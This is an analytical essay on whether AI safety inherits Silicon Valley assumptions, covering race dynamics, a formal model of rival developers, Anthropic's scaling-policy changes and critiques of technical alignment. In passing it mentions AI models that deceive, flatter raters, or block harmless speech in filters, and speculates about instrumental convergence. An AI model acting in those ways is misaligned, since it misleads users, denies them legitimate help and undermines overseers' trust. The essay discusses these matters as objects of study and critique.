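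*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a clearer example of treating technology's effects as fixed in Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", which refers to the hope that AI could give democracies a permanent advantage. The idea that a new medium brings its own politics has a long history in California, and Barbrook and Cameron traced it to McLuhan. But Amodei didn't expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he was stating a goal more than making a prediction.

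Some evidence supports Kapoor and colleagues. AI has raised programmers' coding activity much more than their software releases, presumably because people still have to review, test and make decisions. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that institutions need serious reform and that alignment is only one of many defences. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

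The EA Forum post disagrees, arguing that AGI would replace human labour and judgement in every field, which would include the reviewers and managers who are now the bottleneck. Dafoe's mechanism gives companies a reason to allow this. A firm that drops human review may move faster than one that keeps it, and its rivals then have to decide whether they can keep it and still compete. Institutions can resist this pressure, but only if their rules apply to everyone who matters, as aviation safety rules apply to every airline.

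Institutions also slow some uses of AI much more than others. A hospital has to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and satisfy its regulator before patients benefit, but a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital's computers without anyone's approval.

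## Does AI safety treat market competition and the AI race as facts of nature?

When AI developers compete, each has a reason to trade caution for speed, a pressure that safety researchers call "race dynamics". Critics mostly accept that the pressure exists, but they object that people in the field talk about it as though it were a natural force that nobody started and nobody can stop. If the race will go on whatever anyone does, the only question left is who should win it, and a careful person seems to have a duty to join.

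The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), complains of a "capitalistic story that makes technical advance tantamount to an inevitable law of nature". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) links this way of talking to venture capital and the Californian ideology. Investors who say they are reducing existential risk can present extreme risk-taking "as an ethical duty rather than a gamble".

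A single company can't opt out of competition on its own, just as OpenAI can't stop Google from competing with it. But all the companies and their governments could agree to compete differently. A shop that closes on Sundays by itself loses customers to its neighbours, yet nearly all German shops close on Sundays because the law applies to all of them. AI safety has adopted Silicon Valley's assumption about markets only if it assumes that the whole industry has as little choice about competition as a single firm does.

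### Alexander's "Moloch"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger in the rationalist community, wrote the field's best-known essay on competition, "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). The title comes from *Howl*, a poem Allen Ginsberg wrote in the Bay Area in 1955. Moloch was a god to whom people sacrificed children, and Alexander used the name for any competition in which everyone has to sacrifice something they value and nobody ends up ahead.

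His favourite example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers install one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others drop to $699. They have the same reason to switch theirs off, and if they all do, everyone is back to earning nothing.

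Alexander called this the core of his objection to libertarianism. Gingrich and the Tofflers expected the electronic marketplace to set people free, but Alexander thought a sufficiently intense market would destroy everything people care about except success in the market. So the essay is a poor example of inherited faith in markets.

"Meditations on Moloch" is a better example of fatalism. Alexander listed checks on such traps, including spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws or customs. He expected technology to weaken most of these and didn't think coordination could keep up. He compared institutions to rivers whose course depends on the terrain, much as Barnett and colleagues later compared civilisation to a stream. He accepted that people can redirect the rivers by digging canals, but concluded that the only lasting escape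 was a superintelligence with human values, powerful enough to suppress all its competitors, which gives anyone who agrees with him a strong motive to build one.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that making them 95 percent selfish would change the outcome. That change would not be enough to save the lake in Alexander's example. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $1 each, so he would have to care about their money about 30 percent as much as his own to leave it on.

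Some real communities have done better than the fish farmers because they didn't rely on goodwill alone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described one in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to graze more cows on the shared alp than they could feed through the winter, and the villagers appointed an official to fine people who broke it. Ostrom also found communities whose rules had failed, and a village can count its cows much more easily than a government can inspect a foreign data centre. But Törbel shows that people in a trap can sometimes get out of it without help from a king or a superintelligence.

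### Anthropic's argument for building at the frontier

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained why it was building a technology it feared. It argued that more computing power had made models predictably better, so AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train such systems to behave reliably. It added that the most serious problems might appear only in models close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so somebody who put safety first needed to have large models.

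The argument about large models is good, and it doesn't depend on Californian attitudes. Researchers can't learn much about deception from a model too weak to deceive anyone. But this shows only that safety researchers need access to the best models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models it didn't build, and a government could require companies to give outside researchers much deeper access than they have now. Anthropic answered that research isn't enough, because somebody also has to put the results into real products quickly.

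Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the AI transition to take centuries, but that it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". This treats the speed of AI development as something Anthropic can predict and prepare for but not change, which is strange for an AI company because its own decisions affect that speed.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety research on large models might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back from the public until the gap between Claude and the best released models was smaller. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* found the outlook cogent but asked how likely it was to accelerate the race. The worry was reasonable, since Anthropic now sells some of the most capable models in the world.

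A later statement of the argument, quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika, calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. kouteiheika replied that the real danger was the rich and powerful keeping the technology for themselves. Anthropic's bet doesn't protect anyone against that. The bet also depends heavily on the assumption that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, but every new competitor gives the existing ones another reason to hurry.

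### A model of two rival teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, all connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

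Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the rival.
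- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − D, which is worth s − D to the rival.

The rival stays behind as long as overtaking is no better:

s − D ≤ s(1 − e)

Subtracting s from both sides leaves −D ≤ −se, so s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

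For example, take a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, staying behind would be worth 0.25 to the rival and overtaking almost 0.3, so the rival would overtake. At a safety level of 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 and the rival has nothing to gain. With the same lead and other levels of enmity, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (0.2 ÷ e, at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
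|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row. Only the teams' attitude to each other changes, and it makes the difference between probable disaster and none. A longer lead would also help, but only one team can gain it, while both can become less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues called enmity something people "can work on" by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. OpenAI made a promise of this type in its 2018 charter, saying that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project.

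One of the field's earliest formal models of the race did not treat competition as fixed. It also gives a reason to be wary of Anthropic's founding argument. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team knows the others' capabilities, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 75 percent with three. Anthropic could reply that the model gives every team the same motives, and that it joined the race because it was more careful than the others. That would help only if Anthropic stays more careful while competing.

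In the model, openness can make disaster more likely. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent if every team knows every team's capability. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But secrecy also makes it hard for rivals to reach an agreement or check that others are keeping it.

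The model leaves out governments and customers. It also leaves out mistakes about risk, because it assumes that each team knows how dangerous its own AI is. A team that wrongly thinks its system is safe may race regardless of its enmity toward other teams. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, though some precautions make a product better. Its percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

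### Chiang on superintelligence and capitalism

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technologists fear superintelligence because they imagine it as a company like their own. The essay has become one of the most influential attacks on AI safety from the left.

It starts from the claim that the machines in these warnings pursue a single goal without limit. Elon Musk had described an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. The claim is a fair account of many warnings from that period, including Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. It fits the systems companies have built since less well, because they may have no single fixed goal.

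Chiang then claimed that technology companies already behave like this, trying to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang said corporations lack "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people in charge presumably have this ability, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

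Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agreed with much of this. He wrote that Facebook's employees know people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligence might be in a similar position. Chiang's point about insight also weakens his own case. Chiang found it odd that a machine able to solve problems no human could would never question its goal, but the companies he describes are full of intelligent people and, by his account, don't question their goals.

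The weakest premise is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could imagine it "taking almost any form with equal justification", such as a kindly genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. One of Alexander's readers, MrBubu, answered that a machine that cared only about theorems could still use the atoms in people's bodies to build a bigger brain, which is another example of instrumental convergence. Another reader, petealexharris, pointed out that if superintelligence could equally well take any of a billion forms, nobody has grounds for thinking most of them are safe.

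Chiang's argument also depends on the fear coming from Silicon Valley's experience of itself. Alexander replied that it came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago. This slightly understates the Californian connection, because Yudkowsky was writing on a Californian group's mailing list and hoping for Silicon Valley money. Wiener is a better counterexample, since he described the runaway bottle factory in 1960. A bottle factory is also a business, but Wiener was deliberately comparing machines with business, so his example isn't an unconscious projection.

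Chiang concluded from this that the fears are probably sincere but don't "reflect a real threat". That doesn't follow even if every premise is true. Alexander compared the argument to dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities warn about it and Hollywood has a record of sexual harassment. Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and using AI only as a comparison. Chiang did make that comparison, but he also said that recent advances gave him no reason to worry about superintelligence.

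The reader yodelyak drew a more useful point from Chiang's essay, arguing that companies that put money first are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so anyone worried about the AI should also worry about the companies. On this reading, Chiang described part of the risk. A company might release a system it knows to be dangerous because a rival is about to release one, whether or not anyone is projecting.

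In the essay, Chiang quoted a saying popularised by the critic Fredric Jameson, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. The saying is uncomfortable for a company that can describe human extinction in detail but sees no way to stop building AI.

### Is there a race between the United States and China?

When people propose that companies slow down together, the usual reply is that China would then take the lead. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University distinguished the danger of merely talking about a race from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Governments that believe they are in a race may refuse to discuss safety with the other side, and may cut corners because they expect it to do the same. Talk of a race can therefore cause one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended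 presenting AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

The "missile gap" shows how such talk can go wrong. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States went on building hundreds, and the Soviet Union later built hundreds of its own.

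In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" and argued there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence. The United States and China are certainly rivals in AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. China has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its best models are only some months behind America's, and DeepSeek, one of its leading developers, says it wants to build AGI.

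But this isn't evidence that both governments are trying to build superintelligence first. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, with a target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A country could meet that target with AI well short of superintelligence. American officials can fairly answer that China might have a secret programme, or might start one later, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after signing a ban. That possibility is a good reason to insist that any agreement include inspections, but it doesn't justify assuming that China would refuse an agreement.

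### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, dropped the implied promise to pause. The company's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

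Yet Anthropic wrote in the same policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise to stop because of what it expected its competitors to do, which makes this the clearest case in AI safety of what the critics describe.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to check Anthropic's reasoning. In the worst row of the table, enmity is 1 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader publicly committed to complete safety, the rival would no longer have to hurry and could win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader would lose, but the chance of disaster would fall to about 20 percent.

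Adding a third team can reverse the result. If the third team is only 0.05 behind the second, those two teams race each other once the leader holds back, the safety level falls to 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises to 95 percent. So Anthropic's argument works if the companies that keep racing are close together and hostile to each other, as OpenAI and Google may well be, but not if a pause by Anthropic would relieve the pressure on them.

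Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass the same danger threshold. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and note that it has not lowered its existing safeguards. They also think that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, lobby much harder for regulation than it has. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company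 could slow down without help from regulators.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has the lead. If all its serious competitors have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards, and delay development if necessary. These promises follow much the same logic as D/e, where a leader can be more cautious when its lead is longer or its rivals are less threatening. Anthropic therefore treats competition as something that can change, but it judges for itself whether it has.

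The first version of the policy is evidence that competition can also spread caution. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic had hoped for this and called it a "race to the top". Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now copy Anthropic's retreat.

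### Coxon's resignation and the proposals that followed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon wrote in posts that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

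One researcher's resignation hardly slows a company down, but this one changed what executives were willing to say. The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) reported that industry leaders were urging coordinated slowdowns and regulation. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, describes widespread distrust of this sudden willingness, and even a suspicion that the resignation was a publicity stunt. The distrust is understandable, since an executive who doesn't expect every competitor to agree can safely offer to slow down if they all do. Still, such offers make it harder for companies to use the excuse that their competitors would never stop.

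On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports the main complaint, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers want AI to go faster, so they can't all have had the same objection. But a safety organisation started the campaign, and many safety researchers signed. They evidently didn't accept that joining the race was responsible.

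Sam Altman called the technological future "unstoppable" in 2021, but on 30 November 2026 he and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

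Any such agreement needs a way to measure models' abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Kaplan answered on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards and can improve its abilities without improving its predictions of text.

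Kaplan's objections are serious, but they concern a measuring instrument. In February he said that pausing made no sense while competitors were blazing ahead, but by December he was discussing with a competitor how both companies might be held back. Neither has yet accepted a limit that requires it to give anything up. By publishing figures, they also take the risk Armstrong and colleagues identified, that a company may speed up when it learns how close its rival is.

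The American and Chinese governments have moved a short way in the same direction. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that they had set up talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Neither side put that in a written statement after the talks, so neither government has an agreed text to hold the other to.

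## Is alignment a technical fix for a political problem?

Even if AI stays "always under human control", as the Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks put it, someone still has to decide which humans control it and for what purpose. Alignment research leaves a similar question open, because a system can do what its designers intend and still serve goals that other people oppose. Critics think the field treats the political question of what powerful machines should be for as an engineering problem, a habit they trace to Silicon Valley.

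### Morozov's definition of solutionism

The technology writer Evgeny Morozov called this habit "solutionism" in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In an extract on the Policy Options website, he defines it as recasting complex social situations as neat problems with computable solutions, or as processes that the right algorithm could optimise. He borrowed the word from architects and urban planners, who use it as an insult for grand answers to questions that nobody has examined properly.

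Morozov accepted that many of the problems solutionists work on are urgent, and he didn't object to technology as such. A water filter, for example, is an ordinary technical solution to dirty water. It becomes solutionist if it gives officials an excuse to ignore a factory that is illegally polluting the water upstream. Morozov's own example was online university courses. They can teach facts cheaply, but he thought universities existed to teach critical thinking, so the courses solved a different problem. He feared that administrators would choose them anyway because they produce more graduates per dollar.

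Even Morozov uses a technical fix in his own life. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a 2013 interview with the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, he discussed locking his phone and Internet cable in a safe with a timed lock so that he can write. Schüll called the safe a perfect example of what he attacks, an individual fix that leaves the wider system alone. He largely conceded the point, but the safe still helped him write. A technical fix can work without changing the politics, so the important question is whether anyone offers it as a substitute for a political remedy.

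### An assistant answers a question about rent control

Suppose somebody asks an AI assistant whether their city should cap rents. Part of the answer depends on evidence, such as what happened to the supply of flats in cities that capped rents. The rest depends on how much weight to give the interests of existing tenants, landlords, and people who want to move to the city but can't find a flat.

The developer first needs a policy for questions about rent caps. The assistant could refuse to answer, set out the arguments or recommend something. Engineers then have to make the assistant follow the policy, which is hard. A model trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter them, telling tenants that caps work and landlords that they don't. It may follow the policy in English but not in Spanish, or invent a study. Engineers can measure and reduce these faults without having an opinion about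 rent caps.

Measurement can't tell them which answers deserve a high rating. Suppose 70 tenants and 30 landlords rate two draft answers:

| | Tenants who approve | Landlords who approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 63 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 66 |
| Answer B | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 60 |

If the developer wants the answer with the most approval overall, A wins. If it wants the answer that has the most approval from whichever group likes it least, B wins easily. Either rule takes a few lines of code, but choosing between them means choosing whose values count, as does deciding to recruit 70 tenants and 30 landlords.

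If an AI model refuses to answer contested questions, somebody still has to decide which questions are too contested. In the United States in 1960, interracial marriage would have been one of them.

Morozov would also ask whether the assistant should do this at all. He complained to Schüll that lawyers and philosophers discuss how to make an algorithm ethical but not when people should build one. Making the assistant perfectly balanced would not settle whether a few companies should be advising so many voters.

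### Cegłowski and the "programming problem"

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made this charge humorously in a talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He called superintelligence "The Idea That Eats Smart People". In his account, believers reason that if the fate of trillions of future beings depends on AI, then AI research matters more than work on malaria or war, and a twenty-year-old developer becomes one of the most important people alive. He thought they had noticed that the world was not a programming problem and wanted to turn it into one by designing a godlike machine.

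One of his targets, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition", fits the description well. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on the wishes that converged. On rents, it would predict what tenants and landlords would agree on after long reflection. Somebody would still have to decide whose wishes to include and what to do if they never converged.

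Cegłowski's arguments against the danger itself are weaker. He said intelligence belongs to whole civilisations, since Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip on a desert island. But an AI with an Internet connection could draw on the rest of civilisation. He also said that people who can't build a secure webcam have no hope of programming lasting morality into a machine that rewrites itself. That is a reason to doubt that alignment will work, and therefore not to build the machine.

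He also compared AI risk to string theory because nobody could test it by experiment. That was a fair complaint in 2016, but safety researchers now run experiments that use stress tests and small-scale demonstrations to make the risk of rogue AI tangible. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, examines a sample of these experiments.

Cegłowski complained, as O'Sullivan later did, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. He imagined the atomic scientists worrying so much about setting fire to the atmosphere that they forgot they were making a bomb. But the physicists at Los Alamos were right to check whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and doing so didn't stop anyone from worrying about the bomb itself.

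### "AGI-ism" and the case for a wider approach

In a 2023 New York Times essay, *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Morozov called the belief that AGI will solve society's problems "A.G.I.-ism" and treated it as a product of neoliberalism, the politics that prefers markets to public provision. He thought this belief would lead people to trust private companies over public bodies, adapt to bad conditions rather than change them, and value efficiency over everything else.

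This is a strong criticism of anyone who wants to make AI safe so that it can end poverty. It works less well against people who want to ban superintelligence, since they aren't offering AI as a substitute for anything.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in the journal Science in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made a more practical case. They called the field's technical agenda inadequate and wrote that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that this means studying AI's risks within the larger social systems it belongs to. For the rent question, that would mean finding out who asks the assistant, who profits from its answers and what people do with them. Lazar and Nelson also noted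 that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

They are right that a technically flawless assistant could still do harm. But the word "only" goes too far if it means social study could replace technical work, because an assistant that flatters landlords still needs retraining.

Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology and later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, makes a related criticism from inside the field. He thinks safety researchers have assumed, without examining it, that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, although AI systems have no evolutionary history of struggling to survive. This assumption affects the politics, because the main problem is giving AI the right goals if it is a creature with a will of its own, but who owns it matters more if it is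 a collection of tools.

### How AI safety decides what it knows

An engineering culture can leave out political questions without getting any technical answer wrong. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, looked for this kind of influence in AI safety's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had become one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

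Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and keeps up with safety papers through the forums. Nobody has to tell the student what to believe, because the community supplies the questions, the reading and the career, and people who followed the same route judge the results.

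A community can be open to criticism and still choose which questions critics address. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk. This was unusually open for a funder, but the fund mainly asked how likely AGI and catastrophe were and when AGI would arrive, so somebody who thought the ownership of AI mattered more would have struggled to enter. The fund collapsed with the exchange that November.

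Cardiology, like AI safety, has its own journals, career ladders and prizes. But AI safety grew up largely outside universities, and Transformer suggests that it may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its weaknesses. The field may be less closed than it was, as *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* finds that researchers with mixed credentials now connect universities and companies. Those connections don't include groups outside both, such as tenants' groups and trade unions.

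### What executives and manifestos reveal

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for solutionism and related beliefs in 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei and Andreessen. Pérez-Urbina coded sentences for excessive faith in technology or opposition to it, gave each code a weight of 1 or 2, and adjusted for the length of the text. The score is:

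adherence = points for the doctrine − points against it

The 14 texts ranged from Andreessen's two essays, which showed an extreme, one-sided faith in technology, to Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, which strongly opposed such faith. Ten promised a near-utopia and also presented technology as the main or inevitable source of progress. All except Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged risks, and each of those 13 then managed or justified the risks in a way that favoured technology.

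The finding about risks is weaker evidence of solutionism than it appears, because the scoring partly presupposes it. Acknowledging a risk earns one point against solutionism, and proposing a technical remedy earns two points for it. An executive who writes that models may deceive people, and that the company is developing tests to catch them, therefore scores a net one point for solutionism. Almost any alignment research would score the same way, even when the problem is technical. Pérez-Urbina calls the scores heuristics and warns against treating them as measures of what anyone believes.

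*The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares three camps using one text from each: a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. For each text, the paper examines the desired future, who wins and loses in it, the role of science, and how much people can change. MIRI prioritises human survival, Andreessen growth, and DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and a right to refuse harmful systems.

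Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat technology's path as fixed, which narrows the choices open to governments. Their own evidence suggests otherwise, since MIRI wants an "off switch" and DAIR wants a right of refusal, and both demands assume that people can stop. MIRI and DAIR disagree about who is in danger, but both are willing to tell engineers not to build something, which is nearly the opposite of solutionism.

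Manifestos are also a limited guide to a whole field. Schüll raised this with Morozov in 2013, after he had mocked people who track their own sleep and diet. She had spent time with these self-trackers and found them playful and full of self-doubt, but Morozov answered that he couldn't stand them.

### Race in the safety literature

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, uses a far larger sample. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent, overtaking AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11 percent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

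Silva and Oduro draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were humanity in general. They infer that in AI safety, harm to him counts as catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere bias.

Part of this result comes from the researchers' method. They told the models to put most papers on social bias in language models under ethics, which left few papers on race that could count as safety. They acknowledge the problem and add a check on vocabulary that doesn't depend on the categories. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. That is better evidence of a divide, though papers might also avoid safety terms because "bias" is the usual word for this kind of harm.

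The numbers fit the theory about catastrophe less well. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about controlling AI, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most studied how models work, how to attack them or how to train them. Safety researchers publish a lot outside these conferences, but the papers in the sample seem to neglect people in general, including rich white people. Ethics also stayed between 5 and 7 percent of all papers as safety grew, although its share fell at the machine learning and language conferences.

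The most useful examples in *Whose Safety?* are studies of safety measures that backfire. Several found that filters for toxic language harmed users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English, and one found that alignment training did too. A filter that blocks a harmless remark because of the speaker's dialect isn't doing what its designers intended, which is an alignment failure by the field's own definition. A researcher can fix it without accepting Wynter's philosophy.

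### What alignment researchers can reply

Democratic control of AI needs alignment research just as much as corporate control does. If a city's voters agreed, by a procedure everyone thought fair, on how an assistant should discuss rent control, they would still need an assistant that did as they had agreed. But an assistant that reliably follows instructions would also follow a censor's, so the better alignment works, the more it matters who gives the instructions.

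The field has also moved beyond engineering. Nearly half the people in the 2025 headcount did policy, advocacy or other non-technical work. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society noted in its account that much safety work had left out community advocacy groups, and asked how the public could keep challenging the rules used to train a model, as citizens challenge their constitutions in court.

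In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a test model on the results. The organisers looked for rules supported by groups that otherwise disagreed. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it helps least on questions like rent control, where there may be none. Anthropic also kept the power to decide what to do with the results.

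Research on "pluralistic alignment" deals with disagreement more directly. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three kinds of pluralistic model. Asked whether to cap rents, the first would set out every reasonable position. The second would argue from whichever viewpoint the user requested. The third would favour a cap about as often as people in a chosen population do. All three avoid imposing a single answer, but somebody still has to decide which positions are reasonable, which viewpoints to allow or which population to copy.

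Defenders can add that anyone may join the field and change it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a definition under which AI safety includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would already include research on discrimination. Others want a narrower field. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund called it "totally absurd" to confuse risks to civilisation with how many women in headscarves appear in generated pictures of mechanics. They are certainly different problems, but he picked a trivial example, whereas Silva and Oduro cite a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care.

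Newcomers can change a field only if they have some say in which questions it addresses. For example, a tenants' organiser who may comment on a model's rules, but not on whether a city should use the model, is limited to questions the engineers have chosen.

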